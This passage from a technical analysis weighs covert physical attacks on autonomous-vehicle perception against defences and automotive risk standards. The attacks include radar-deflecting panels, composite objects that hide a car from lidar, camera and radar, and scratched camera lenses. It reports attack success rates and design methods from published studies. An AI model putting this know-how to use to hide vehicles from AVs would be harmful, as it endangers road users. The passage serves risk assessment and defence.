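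Attacks are presumably so rare that most alarms would be false even with a low false-alarm rate. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, though still a good reason to slow down. Suppose, for illustration, that one suspicious cluster in 100,000 is an attack, and that a defence catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless clusters. Only about one alarm in 1,100 would then be real.

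An attacker could respond by adding more objects than the attack needs. Zhang and colleagues say this might defeat the 2024 defence, which assumes that the attacker uses as few as possible. But every extra object takes time to attach and gives the driver something else to notice, so trying to evade the software this way may make people more likely to discover the attack.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) notes that researchers working on perception defences implicitly assume the defences will succeed in most cases. The rates above make that assumption reasonable for the attacks the team tested, all of which hide a vehicle from lidar. They provide no evidence about hidden pedestrians or radar.

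*Who is in Control?* (2020) proposes a radar defence against attackers who transmit false signals. Checking for a foreign transmitter would not reveal TileMask panels, because they transmit nothing. Retraining RODNet made the panels less effective, but detecting the car does not reveal the panel attached to it.

### Which vehicle and which access window each measure covers

| Measure | Vehicle it protects or examines | Access windows covered | Measured performance against attached objects |
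|---|---|---|---|
| Driver walks around the car | Carrier vehicle | Before a trip and short park | No rate available |
| Depot inspection | Victim AV | Before a trip; later tampering only when the AV returns | No rate available |
| Exterior cameras | Any vehicle that has them | All three, if the cameras are on | No rate available |
| Blockage detection | Victim AV's own sensors | All three, once the AV is driving | No rate available |
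| Comparison of sensors | Victim AV's own sensors and the vehicles around it | All three | No rate available |
| 2024 lidar defence | Vehicle ahead of the victim AV | All three | Finds 81–97% on recorded data and 81–89% on roads; no false cars in 30 simulated frames |
| 2025 lidar defence | Vehicle ahead of the victim AV | All three | Finds 88–95% on recorded data; false cars in 0–2.1% of simulated frames |

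The two lidar defences and the sensor comparison also work when the attacker owns the carrier vehicle, because they examine the scene as the AV approaches. But no check that runs on the victim AV can prevent someone from attaching an object to a stranger's car. Only that car's driver, a bystander or the car's own cameras could detect the object before an AV approaches from behind.

### What investigators could find

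A passive object has to stay in place to work, so it will often still be there after a crash. If an AV hits a car carrying TileMask panels, the panels might shatter, but someone who asks why the AV failed to detect the car would have reason to examine the pieces of tilted metal. If nobody asks, the pieces could pass for a broken sign.

Sensor recordings may be better evidence, if the AV saved them and they survived the crash. Investigators could replay the lidar data through the 2024 defence, which takes a few seconds per frame, an acceptable delay in a laboratory. The defence identifies the deleted points, so it would also indicate where on the car the object was.

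They could also use a slower method that looks for shadows, the empty regions the laser cannot reach behind a solid object. An object on the roof may confuse the detector, but the car beneath it still casts a shadow. In the 2025 comparison, this method found 83% of hidden obstacles and took 17 or 18 seconds per frame. It can show that something was in the road, but not that it was a car.

Scratches on a camera cover would be harder to interpret, particularly if the crash added more. Recordings from earlier trips could help, because a scratch stays in the same place and would produce similar streaks whenever light came from the same direction. The first recording with such a streak would narrow down when the damage occurred, and therefore which depot records or camera footage to check.

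## Whether a perception error would lead to a crash

An attached object can cause a crash only if several conditions hold, and researchers usually report success rates for just one of them. The argument that an object attached to another car would lead to harm has six premises. The table gives each premise a probability for a single day, assuming that all the premises above it hold. These probabilities are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

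| Premise | Invented probability | Chance that it and all earlier premises hold |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker reaches the car and attaches the object | 50% | 50% |
| Nobody notices the object that day | 40% | 20% |
| A victim AV comes up behind the car | 5% | 1% |
| The object fools the perception model in the conditions at that moment | 60% | 0.6% |
| The error survives sensor fusion and tracking | 20% | 0.12% |
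| The AV has no other reason to slow down | 30% | 0.036% |

The result is about 1 in 2,800. Multiplying many probabilities gives a low result even when each one is high. Six premises with a 90% chance each, for example, would give only 53%. If the object is on the AV's own camera, the two vehicles don't have to meet, and removing that premise while keeping the other numbers the same gives 0.72%, or about 1 in 140.

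### Repeated meetings and many vehicles

AVs can encounter an object more than once if it stays in place. When an AV is behind the car, the last three premises give a 3.6% chance of a crash (60% × 20% × 30%). If the encounters were independent, the chance of at least one crash in 20 encounters would be 1 − (1 − 0.036)²⁰, or about 52%.

Real meetings would not be independent, because the cars in a fleet may all run the same software. If that software detects the carrier vehicle the first time, it will probably detect it the twentieth time too. In the extreme case, where the software version alone determines the outcome, the chance after 20 meetings is still 3.6%.

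Discovery also limits the benefit of waiting. Suppose the meetings are independent, with a crash probability *r* at each one, and that after each meeting there is a probability *d* that someone removes the object. However long the attacker waits, the chance of a crash cannot exceed

*r* / (*r* + *d* − *rd*)

With *r* at 3.6% and *d* at 20%, the limit is about 16%.

An attacker could instead tamper with many cars. A thousand independent attempts at 0.036% each give about a 30% chance of at least one crash. But at the invented access rate, about 500 of those attempts would fail at the first step, and any of those failures could lead to an arrest. The attacker also couldn't predict which car would crash, so this approach might suit someone who wants to discredit an AV company, but not someone who wants to injure a particular driver.

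### One object against three sensors

In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (MobiCom 2024), Zhu and colleagues, the team behind TileMask, tested whether an attack could work against sensor fusion by hiding a car from lidar, camera and radar at the same time.

The team considered combining three existing attacks: stickers for the camera, drones for the lidar and a transmitter for the radar. They rejected this as almost impossible because the attacker would have a limited window to target each sensor and would have to keep all three attacks synchronised. Their own design avoids this problem by using a single type of object. The limited window concerns the timing of separate attacks on an approaching AV, so it does not measure how long someone has with a parked car.

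That object is a board with a coloured patch and metal foil. The colours affect the camera's detector, and the board's position affects the lidar's detector by adding or blocking laser points. The tilted foil deflects radar waves away from the receiver, as TileMask's tiles do.

The conventional radar software in this study registers an object when a peak in the echo rises above a threshold based on background noise. The foil therefore does not have to cover the whole car, as long as it pushes the car's peak below the threshold. Developers could lower the threshold, but the radar would then raise more false alarms about trees and lamp posts.

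TileMask attacks a neural network instead, but the team states in the fusion paper that the radar models in existing fused systems do not rely on deep learning. If so, TileMask's 93% success rate is weak evidence about those systems, and the foil is the more relevant attack.

To design the objects, the researchers searched for the lowest value of

*M* + *αN* + *βL*

where *M* is the fusion system's confidence that a car is present, *N* is the number of objects and *L* is their total area. The constants *α* and *β* penalise designs that are more expensive and easier to see.

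### The road tests and the Apollo simulation

The team again drove their Lincoln towards a Honda sedan, this time from 30 metres away to 5 metres. In two scenes, a pair of drones held the objects near the Honda. In another test, the team attached the objects to the Honda, disguising one as an advertising poster and the other as part of a roof sign on a rack. They applied a strict rule that counted the Honda as detected if any of the AV's three sensors detected it.

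| Test | Frames | Lidar | Camera | Radar | Any sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone scenes, no objects | 343 | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Drone scenes, with objects | 351 | 4% | 7% | 0% | 10% |
| Car signs, no objects | 161 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car signs, with objects | 138 | 6% | 1% | 0% | 6–7% |

The paper gives no combined figure for the car signs, but the figures for the separate sensors imply one of 6% to 7%.

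The drone attack worked about as well when the AV approached from slightly to one side, when another vehicle passed, and at speeds from 5 to 20 miles an hour. It was less effective at short range. No sensor detected the Honda beyond 15 metres, but at least one detected it in 5% of frames between 15 and 10 metres and in 24% between 10 and 5 metres.

A comparison using 100 recorded street scenes and simulated radar shows why the attack has to defeat every sensor. An earlier rooftop object, designed against cameras and lidar, cut the camera's detection rate to 1% and the lidar's to 51%. The radar still found every car, so the object hid none of them after fusion. The new objects cut the detection rate after fusion to 6%. With the objects in random positions, the system still found 99% of the cars, so simply adding foil and colour to a car is unlikely to hide it.

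Zhu and colleagues then fed perception results from the two drone scenes into Apollo to test its planner. The AV stopped 8 metres short of the Honda when the objects were absent, but hit it in both scenes when they were present. The paper does not describe generating new sensor data as the simulated AV changed speed, and the collisions happened only in software. A later poster by Zhu and colleagues repeats the perception results without adding a driving test.

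The simulated collisions also come from the drone version of the attack, in which nothing is attached to the Honda. This version is not passive, because the drones have to be in position when the AV arrives. The car signs are closer to a covertly attached object, and they hid the car at least as well as the drones did, but the team reports no driving simulation for them.

Using the signs on a stranger's car would raise two further difficulties. A roof rack and sign take more work to fit than a poster, and the driver would be more likely to notice them. The attacker would also lose control of the setting. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses the road, background, weather and carrier vehicle, and designs the objects for that scene. They argue that a single success in the chosen place is enough. This is reasonable for an attacker who parks their own car there, but a stranger may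 drive the objects somewhere quite different.

### Braking distance and the tracker's memory

Whether late detection causes a crash depends on speed. The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. Take a delay of 0.3 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, purely as an illustration. An AV then needs about 8 metres to stop from 20 miles an hour (32 km/h), 18 metres from 50 km/h and 63 metres from 100 km/h.

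As with TileMask, Zhu and colleagues argue that detections at close range come too late for braking and that the tracker may discard them as false alarms. At 50 km/h, 10 metres is clearly too short a distance to stop in. At 32 km/h, the highest speed they tested, an AV could barely stop in time if it braked on its first detection at 10 metres, but a tracker that requires several detections could delay braking until it is too late.

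But the AV may already have been tracking the car. A tracker with the typical settings that Xiao and colleagues describe keeps an object for 2 seconds after the last detection. An AV at 32 km/h covers about 18 metres in that time, and one at 50 km/h covers about 28. If either AV had detected the Honda just before coming within 30 metres of it, its tracker would still include the Honda when the AV needed to start braking.

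The drone attack has a particular problem, since an AV might detect the car before the drones move into place. Signs on the car are there throughout the approach, so they could prevent the AV from ever tracking it, but only if they work at longer range than the 30 metres where the tests started. Measurements between 30 and 100 metres would therefore be more useful than further tests close to the car.

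In *Towards the Practicality of the Adversarial Attack on Object Tracking* (2023), Ma, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that an attack on detection alone must succeed in more than 60 consecutive frames. They consider this infeasible for the attacks on camera detectors that existed at the time. If an object hides a car in 90% of frames and each frame is independent, the chance of hiding it in 60 frames in a row is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%.

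The independence assumption understates the effect of Zhu and colleagues' attack, because the detector's misses were concentrated beyond 15 metres, where the attack hid the car in every frame. An AV travelling at 5 miles an hour takes almost 7 seconds to get from 30 to 15 metres, long enough for a tracker to drop the car. At 20 miles an hour it takes 1.7 seconds, which is slightly too short. The consequences of an attack can therefore differ considerably with speed even when the perception results barely change.

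Ma and colleagues tried to exploit the tracker instead of outlasting it. Their patch makes the detector place its box in the wrong position, so the tracker wrongly tracks the car as moving out of the lane. This kind of attack could work with only two altered frames. It succeeded in 90% of cases against the YOLOv3 detector and 80% against a detector from Apollo.

The evidence behind these figures is limited. The team used ten video clips, inserted the patches digitally and assumed white-box knowledge of the detector. The pattern also has to change between frames, which a printed sign cannot do, so they suggest using a projector or a monitor on the back of the car. An unwitting driver would presumably notice a monitor on their car. The researchers had not yet tested the effect on a complete driving system.

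### Tests of the whole driving system

A recording cannot show everything that would happen on the road, because an AV's actions change what its sensors detect next. If the AV brakes after one detection, it gets more time and a different view of the object. A closed-loop test includes this feedback by letting the software's decisions move the vehicle.

*On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) examines whether known attacks still work under those conditions. The team, led from the University of California, Irvine, tested two methods, RP2 and FTE, in a representative closed-loop set-up at speeds common on roads with stop signs. Neither caused a collision, a traffic violation or any other system-level effect.

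This result is a clear reason not to treat a detector's error rate as a crash rate. It is an early result for two methods, and the researchers planned a larger study with a vehicle-sized research platform. It does not show that hiding an object can never cause a crash. The researchers' claim that all earlier work on physical object-hiding attacks studied only the AI component is too broad, because Cao and colleagues' adversarial traffic cone had already caused collisions in a simulator.

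These results may differ because of how consistently each attack worked. A simulated AV that missed the cone throughout its approach had no reason to stop, whereas an attack that fails in occasional frames may still give the vehicle enough information to respond. An assessor therefore needs a closed-loop result for the particular object and driving system, rather than a result from another attack.

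Tests on production cars are more realistic than tests on research models. Zolfi and colleagues' Tesla demonstration showed only a recognition error, so it does not establish whether such an error would lead to a collision.

### How rarely researchers test fusion

Two systematic reviews suggest this gap is common. In their 2025 review of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues found that of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (working out where the AV is), researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion.

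Khan and colleagues counted differently in their 2026 review but found a similar pattern. Of the 48 studies they reviewed, 7 investigated attacks on sensor fusion, and some of those manipulated only one sensor. Only 15 studies included real-world tests, and fewer covered varied weather and lighting. Researchers also often recommend fusion as a defence without checking that it would stop the attack they demonstrated.

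Khan and colleagues give practical reasons for these omissions. Testing an attack on fusion may require expensive equipment, a closed track, safety drivers, and expertise in signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering. The lack of tests is therefore not evidence that the attacks would fail. Their probability of success is unknown, so an assessor should give it a wide range.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the missing steps explicit by drawing a graph for each attack, showing how a sensor error could lead to a collision and what conditions each step requires. Two experts drew the graphs independently and resolved their differences, and 15 other researchers gave feedback. In the graph for a physical object that hides something from lidar, a collision requires that lidar dominate sensor fusion, that the error persist reliably, and that the hidden object be close to the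 AV.

The graphs also show that later software can make an error worse. In one example, a laser creates a false moving vehicle at medium range. The prediction module extrapolates its movement into the AV's path, and the planner brakes hard. Placing a false vehicle directly in front of the AV would be more difficult. Tracking and prediction can therefore absorb an error or amplify it, depending on its form. The graphs are qualitative, so they can show which premises an attack needs but not how probable those premises are.

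### Which sensor the software trusts

An AV with several sensors may still rely mainly on one. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, measured this in five research models, two that detect objects and three that estimate depth. They altered either the camera images or the radar points in recorded driving data, but never both.

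Interfering with the camera degraded perception far more than removing radar data did. The strongest simulated extra lens reduced the two detectors' average precision by 23% and 26% and multiplied the average depth error by 1.7 to 3.8. Deleting 70% of the radar points reduced average precision by less than 3% and raised depth error by 2% to 4%.

Moderate interference was often enough to degrade perception. The weakest vertical motion blur reduced one detector's precision by 20% and the other's by 14%. Under the same blur, depth error increased by 251% in the most sensitive model, the figure Zhou and colleagues highlight, and by between 37% and 104% in the other two.

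The researchers attribute the difference to how these models use radar. The detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. Misleading radar data therefore have little influence, but a bad camera image affects every later step.

For a covert attacker, this makes a lens or scratch on the AV's camera look more promising than a radar panel on another car. But deleting a share of the radar points in a scene is different from removing every echo from the car the AV is about to hit, and an average over many objects could hide that failure. The study also measured perception on recorded data, with no driving test.

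Zhu and colleagues found that the camera does not always have the most influence on the fused result. They changed the objects' colour, tilt and position separately, to affect mainly the camera, radar and lidar respectively, and measured each sensor's share of the change in that result. Of the two camera-radar systems, radar accounted for 99% in RRPN and the camera for 77% in CRFNet. In BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, the lidar accounted for 81%. A system that merged finished detections from all three sensors relied on them almost equally.

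An attacker facing RRPN might therefore need to fool only the radar, whereas the same attack on CRFNet could achieve little. Developers can use this kind of analysis to find systems that have three sensors but depend on one. Zhu and colleagues also retrained their system to be less sensitive to objects in the most influential positions, which raised detection under attack from 6% to 50%. A tracker would then have many more chances to find the car, although the team still considers the 50% failure rate high.

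### Other reasons to slow down

Even if perception misses the car completely, the AV may slow down for another reason, such as a red light, a bend, a lower speed limit or another vehicle that it does detect. It may also stop because something looks abnormal, as AVs did when protesters put traffic cones on their hoods.

If an AV slows down for another reason, the collision may do less damage but still happen. Suppose an AV detects a red light but not the car waiting at it. The AV will plan to stop at the line. If it decelerates at a steady rate *a*, its speed at a distance *s* from the line is √(2*as*).

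With gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, the AV would hit the hidden car at about 16 km/h if the car's rear were 5 metres before the line, and at about 36 km/h if the car were further back in the queue, with its rear 25 metres before the line. In practice, the AV would probably detect other cars in the queue and stop behind one of them, but this would not help if the hidden car were last.

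In moving traffic, an AV following a hidden car at the same speed will not hit it unless the car slows down or the AV speeds up. Zhu and colleagues describe no road test with the Honda moving, so their results apply best to a stationary car. An attacker who attaches an object to a car that is about to drive away needs that car to slow or stop in front of an AV later.

### How much the attacker has to know

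Zhu and colleagues again assume that the attacker has white-box knowledge, for the usual reasons: some driving platforms are open source, and an attacker could buy and reverse-engineer the same model of AV. The attacker does not need the victim's own sensor recordings and can instead use simulations or data from the same types of sensor.

The open-source argument is strong for Apollo and Autoware, the two platforms named in it, and for products that closely follow them. It is weaker for a company that keeps its software private. Khan and colleagues say that so few people study such attacks because the fusion logic of commercial AVs is not widely accessible to academic researchers. That secrecy also hinders attackers, unless they have inside help or much better resources.

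An attacker can buy the vehicle if it is sold to the public. A robotaxi that its operator does not sell is a harder target, because the attacker would have to steal one or get the software from another source. Reverse engineering also reveals only one version of the software. If the operator updates the perception model, the attacker's object may be designed for software that the fleet no longer uses.

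How much protection an update gives depends on whether the object still works on the new version. Zhu and colleagues attacked six other fusion systems and reduced detection to between 0% and 10%, but generated new objects for each one. Their results show that the method works on many designs when the attacker has full knowledge of each, but not that a finished object would keep working after an update. Results from other attacks vary too much to show whether one would. For example, the rooftop shapes of Tu and colleagues transferred far better from one detector to another than in the reverse direction.

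Zhang and colleagues also expect attackers to have incomplete knowledge of the victim's sensors, algorithms and current state, and report that black-box versions of attacks are usually weaker. Khan and colleagues find that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while attacks on lidar and radar tend to rely on white-box knowledge. Consistent with this, the blurs and extra lens in Zhou and colleagues' camera-radar study degraded every model without any information about the model's internals. Keeping a system's details secret is therefore a poor defence against crude tampering with a camera, though it helps more against a composite object that has to fool three sensors.

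A developer should still test against a white-box attacker, because software can leak and a system that survives the harder test will usually survive the easier one. But the resulting success rate assumes that the attacker already knows the system's internals. To estimate the risk from an ordinary attacker, an assessor has to multiply by the chance of obtaining that knowledge. If that chance were 10% (also an invented number), the 1 in 2,800 in the opening example would become about 1 in 28,000.

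An insider could change several of the numbers at once. A depot worker already has permission to touch the vehicles and may have a colleague with access to the software. Multiplying population-wide averages would greatly underestimate the risk from such a worker, so an assessor should work through the premises separately for each type of attacker.

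## How the threat is rated in automotive security standards

Few carmakers could calculate the probability of a covert attack, because nobody has measured most of the inputs. ISO/SAE 21434, an international cybersecurity standard for road vehicles published in 2021, instead grades how much effort an attack takes and how serious its consequences would be. The two grades combine into a risk value from 1 to 5, which ranks threats but does not estimate how likely they are.

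### From an asset to a risk value

The standard's procedure is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes its steps, and the table applies them to an AV that fails to detect a car ahead.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The components that together perform a function of the vehicle | The victim AV's sensors and driving software |
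| Asset | Something worth protecting, and the property that matters | The correctness of the AV's list of nearby objects |
| Damage scenario | The harm to road users | The AV hits a stationary car and kills someone |
| Threat scenario | How the asset loses that property | The list omits a car that is there |
| Attack path | The steps that bring this about | Someone designs an object and attaches it to a car, and the AV comes up behind |

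The assessor rates the damage scenario's impact in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) on a scale from negligible to severe. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard to camera attacks and reproduces the criteria, which class life-threatening or fatal injuries as severe and light or moderate injuries as moderate.

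Each attack path then gets an attack feasibility rating from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the rating of the most feasible one. In its example matrix, a threat with severe impact has a risk value of 2 if feasibility is very low, 3 if low, 4 if medium and 5 if high. For major impact, each value is one lower. The company then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

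The impact rating assumes the damage happens, and the feasibility rating reflects the attacker's effort. Neither measures how often an AV approaches the altered car from behind or how often it would have braked anyway, so two attacks with the same risk value can differ greatly in how likely they are to hurt someone.

### Five factors and their points

The standard does not prescribe a way to rate feasibility, but its Annex G gives three examples. The most detailed is the attack-potential method, which adds up points for five factors. More points mean more effort, so a high total gives a low feasibility rating. Breier and Hou reproduce the annex's values:

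| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 1 month (4), 6 months (17), longer (19) |
| Specialist expertise | Layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) |
| Knowledge of the item | Public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) |
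| Equipment | Standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) |

A total of 0–13 points makes the attack's feasibility high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out, so it includes months of laboratory work as well as the seconds spent attaching the object to the car. For an attack path with several steps, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), which predates the final standard, bases the expertise rating on the most demanding step. An attack therefore counts as expert-level if designing the panel takes an expert, even if a layman can attach it.

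The knowledge factor measures how closely a company guards the information an attacker needs, not how much information the attack requires. A white-box attack on Apollo requires complete knowledge of the detector but can still score 0 because anyone can download the code. The same attack on a private system might score 7 or 11.

Assessors also need to check which version of the scale they are using. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10 points for work lasting up to six months, while Breier and Hou give 17. This seven-point difference is wider than the medium or low band, so it can change an attack's rating.

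### The window of opportunity is not an access window

The standard's "window of opportunity" is a score for how restricted the attacker's access is over the whole attack, while an access window is a single period of access. A car parked on the same street every night offers a new access window each evening, so an attacker interrupted on Monday can return on Tuesday. The window of opportunity should therefore be rated easier than a single night would suggest.

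An attacker may also need access to two vehicles, one to study and one to attack. Breier and Hou describe five attacker profiles, including an analyst who buys a unit of the same type and studies it in a laboratory. The analyst has an unlimited window of opportunity for this study. If the attack then requires touching a stranger's car, the window for that step is restricted, even if the attacker owns a spare AV.

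Breier and Hou assign the "difficult" level to an unauthorised third party who has minutes or hours with a victim's vehicle. But their attacker removes an electronic control unit and reinstalls it unnoticed, which is much more work than attaching a sign. "Moderate" is also defensible for an object attached to the outside of a parked car.

Breier and Hou cite industry researchers, Greiner and colleagues, who found that the attack-potential method gives inconsistent results and that analysts understand one of its factors, the window of opportunity, very differently.

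### Four scenarios scored

The scores in the next table are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably choose differently. The scenarios assume a skilled attacker who starts from published research and takes up to a month (4 points). Designing the object requires an expert (6), but the necessary information is public (0).

Equipment scores 4 for the radar panels because, although the materials are cheap, someone has to simulate radar echoes and make parts to a precise shape. It scores 0 for scratches, which He and colleagues made by hand.

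| Scenario | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Total if knowledge is confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object on the attacker's own car | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 14 (medium) | 21 (low) |
| Object on a stranger's parked car | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 (medium) | 25 (very low) |
| Object on a stranger's car at a red light | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 24 (low) | 31 (very low) |
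| Scratches on the lens of a parked AV | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 14 (medium) | 21 (low) |

Changing the knowledge score from public to confidential adds 7 points and lowers every rating. The rating for the stranger's parked car falls two grades, from medium to very low. If the impact is severe, the four risk values fall from 4, 4, 3 and 4 to 3, 2, 2 and 3.

A company could thus halve the risk value of the parked-car attack by deciding that its software is confidential, without changing the vehicle. Breier and Hou would rate knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information and cannot recover it from a purchased unit. An assessor can use this rule to settle the dispute over white-box attackers for a given product. A company is more likely to have such evidence for a robotaxi than for a car sold to the public.

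The window score matters almost as much. If the window for the stranger's parked car is scored "difficult" instead of "moderate", the total rises from 18 to 24 and the rating drops to low, the same as at a red light. "Difficult" is the highest level on the scale, so a half-minute window and an hour-long one get the same score if the assessor considers both difficult.

Crude damage to the lens, by contrast, has high feasibility. A layman with a hard object needs no preparation or inside knowledge, so the attack scores only the 4 points for window of opportunity. Keeping the software secret doesn't change this score. But random scratches generally distort distance estimates less than designed ones, so the assessor should pair this high feasibility with a different damage scenario, such as an AV out of service for repairs. Combining the feasibility of crude vandalism with the impact of a designed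 attack would exaggerate the risk.

### One attack, several ratings

Elapsed time causes the largest changes in the rating, because it depends on what others have already published. Breier and Hou distinguish a first attacker, who has to work out the method, from a follower, who repeats it. They rated a fault attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip accept unauthorised software. The rating was very low for a first attacker with unlimited access, and high, medium or low for followers, depending on who had access to the component.

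The rating for the own-car scenario varies just as much with the assumed attacker. A first attacker who needs six months scores 27 points, which means very low attack feasibility. A follower who is only proficient, needs a week and copies a finished design scores 8, which means high feasibility. If the impact is severe, the risk value is 2 for the first attacker and 5 for the follower.

Breier and Hou recommend rating for the follower, since vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and attack methods spread in that time. This makes sense for a chip whose design never changes, but it may be too pessimistic for an adversarial object, which can stop working when the operator updates the detector. An operator that rarely updates its perception model should still use the follower's score.

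Breier and Hou also give a rule for deciding which attack paths matter. One path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and scores no higher on any of the five factors. The dominated path then cannot raise the risk value. They developed the rule for attacks on chips, but it uses only the factor scores and the consequences, so it applies here too.

In the table, attacks using the attacker's own car and a stranger's car have the same scores except for window of opportunity, where the attacker's own car is easier. If the damage scenario is that an AV hits a stationary car and injures someone, covert attachment does not raise the manufacturer's risk value, because the manufacturer has to deal with the own-car attack anyway.

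This changes if the damage scenario is harm to one particular driver. An attacker's own car cannot endanger that driver in the same way, so covert access affects the rating again. Someone responsible for a threatened person's safety would therefore rate the threat differently from a carmaker considering road users in general.

An attack using the attacker's own car needs more equipment than scratching the AV's lens but has an easier window of opportunity, so an assessor has to keep both paths. Covert access to the AV therefore remains relevant to a manufacturer's assessment, even though covert access to other people's cars matters much less.

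### Methods that grade physical access as least feasible

Annex G also offers a much simpler method based only on the attack vector, the route by which the attacker reaches the system, and not on time, skill or equipment. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent position, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access.

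The third method uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scheme for rating software flaws. It calculates

*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

where the four variables stand for the attack vector, the attack's complexity, the privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. A physical vector has a *V* of 0.20. Breier and Hou show that even with the most favourable values for everything else, *E* reaches only 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. The corresponding maximum for a network attack is 3.89.

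If an assessor classes all four scenarios as physical, both simpler methods rate them very low, so a panel fitted at leisure in a garage gets the same rating as one attached at a red light. The attack-potential method gives a higher rating whenever the total is below 25 points, as it is for every scenario in the table when knowledge is public. With a severe impact, the own-car attack has a risk value of 4 under the attack-potential method and 2 under the other two.

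"Physical" is also a doubtful label for three of the four, because CVSS uses it for attacks in which someone must touch or manipulate the vulnerable component. That describes the scratched lens, but a person attaching a panel to another car never touches the AV. "Adjacent" also fits poorly, because CVSS defines it in terms of shared networks. If an assessor chose it for the panel because the attack reaches the radar from nearby, the feasibility rating would rise from very low to medium under the attack-vector method.

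The choice of rating method can affect how much testing a company does. The standard's Annex E describes four cybersecurity assurance levels, which set how rigorous the engineering work should be. In its example, the level depends on the impact and the attack vector, and a physical attack with severe impact gets only the second-lowest level. A company that followed this example could decide to test less against physical attacks than against remote ones, even with no evidence that its vehicles resist physical attacks.

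The simpler methods make sense for sorting a long list of threats to a vehicle's networks, where physical access does limit an attacker to one car at a time. They are unsuitable for adversarial objects, because the feasibility of such an attack depends mainly on the design work and on who owns the carrier vehicle. Breier and Hou similarly recommend an attack-potential method for hardware attacks that could have serious consequences. They also do not credit a component with resistance until the company has evidence of the required strength. For a detector, the strongest evidence would come from repeating the attack on the production version.

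### Cybersecurity or the safety of intended functionality

The TARA can cover an object on somebody else's car even though the object lies outside the item. An attack path can begin outside the item, as it does when someone sends a vehicle a forged radio message, and the asset under attack, the AV's list of nearby objects, is inside it. The manufacturer cannot install a security measure on the carrier vehicle, so any requirement that follows has to concern the AV's own perception and behaviour.

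The other candidate is ISO 21448 (2022), a standard on the safety of the intended functionality. It covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for some situation, such as a detector that misses an unusually shaped vehicle. The related standard ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed sensor or a software malfunction.

TileMask fits the first description well because no component of the AV breaks, nobody alters its software, and the detector makes an error because its training did not prepare it for such a pattern of echoes. However, ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. The attack works through a functional insufficiency but has a cybersecurity cause.

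Earlier experiments suggest how to divide the work between safety and cybersecurity teams. Ordinary roof cargo can hide a car from a lidar detector, and ISO 21448 covers that risk whether or not attackers exist. But randomly angled metal boards hardly affected the radar network that TileMask fooled. A safety team testing ordinary loads and signs would probably never discover that weakness, because finding it takes a deliberate search for the worst case, which is the cybersecurity team's job.

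The same fix may serve both teams, as training on random rooftop shapes did for lidar. The greater danger is that neither team takes responsibility for the hazard. Safety engineers could exclude the object because someone placed it deliberately, and security engineers could exclude it because it is on another vehicle or rate the threat very low because it is physical. A company can prevent this by recording the hazard once, naming an owner, and linking the record to both assessments.

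Scratching the AV's own lens is easier to classify because it is tampering with part of the item. Ordinary wear can leave similar marks, so the safety assessment also has to consider damaged lenses.

### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

ISO/SAE 21434 is a voluntary standard, but UN Regulation No. 155 is legally binding in countries that apply it. The regulation requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system and assess the risks to each vehicle type before an authority will approve that type for sale. The United States does not use this approval system, so the regulation does not govern Waymo's American fleet.

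Annex 5 contains a list of threats and vulnerabilities that every manufacturer must consider. Breier and Hou mention the extraction of cryptographic keys, debugging ports left over from development, and the manipulation of electronic hardware. Under physical manipulation, the annex also lists altering the information a sensor collects, for example by using a magnet to deceive a gearbox sensor.

This example gives a manufacturer good reason to include a scratched or covered camera, since someone has physically interfered with the vehicle's own sensor. The example applies less clearly to an object on another car. Like the magnet, the object changes what the sensor measures, but the attacker never touches the vehicle under assessment, and the annex does not separately list adversarial objects in the surroundings.

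The list is not exhaustive, however, because the regulation also requires manufacturers to consider any other relevant risk. Published road tests make it hard to argue that an object that hides a car is irrelevant. A manufacturer could still rate the risk as low simply by classing the attack as physical, since the duty to consider a risk does not dictate how to rate it. An approval authority should therefore ask for the reasoning and test results behind the rating as well as the rating itself.

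### How researchers grade the same attacks

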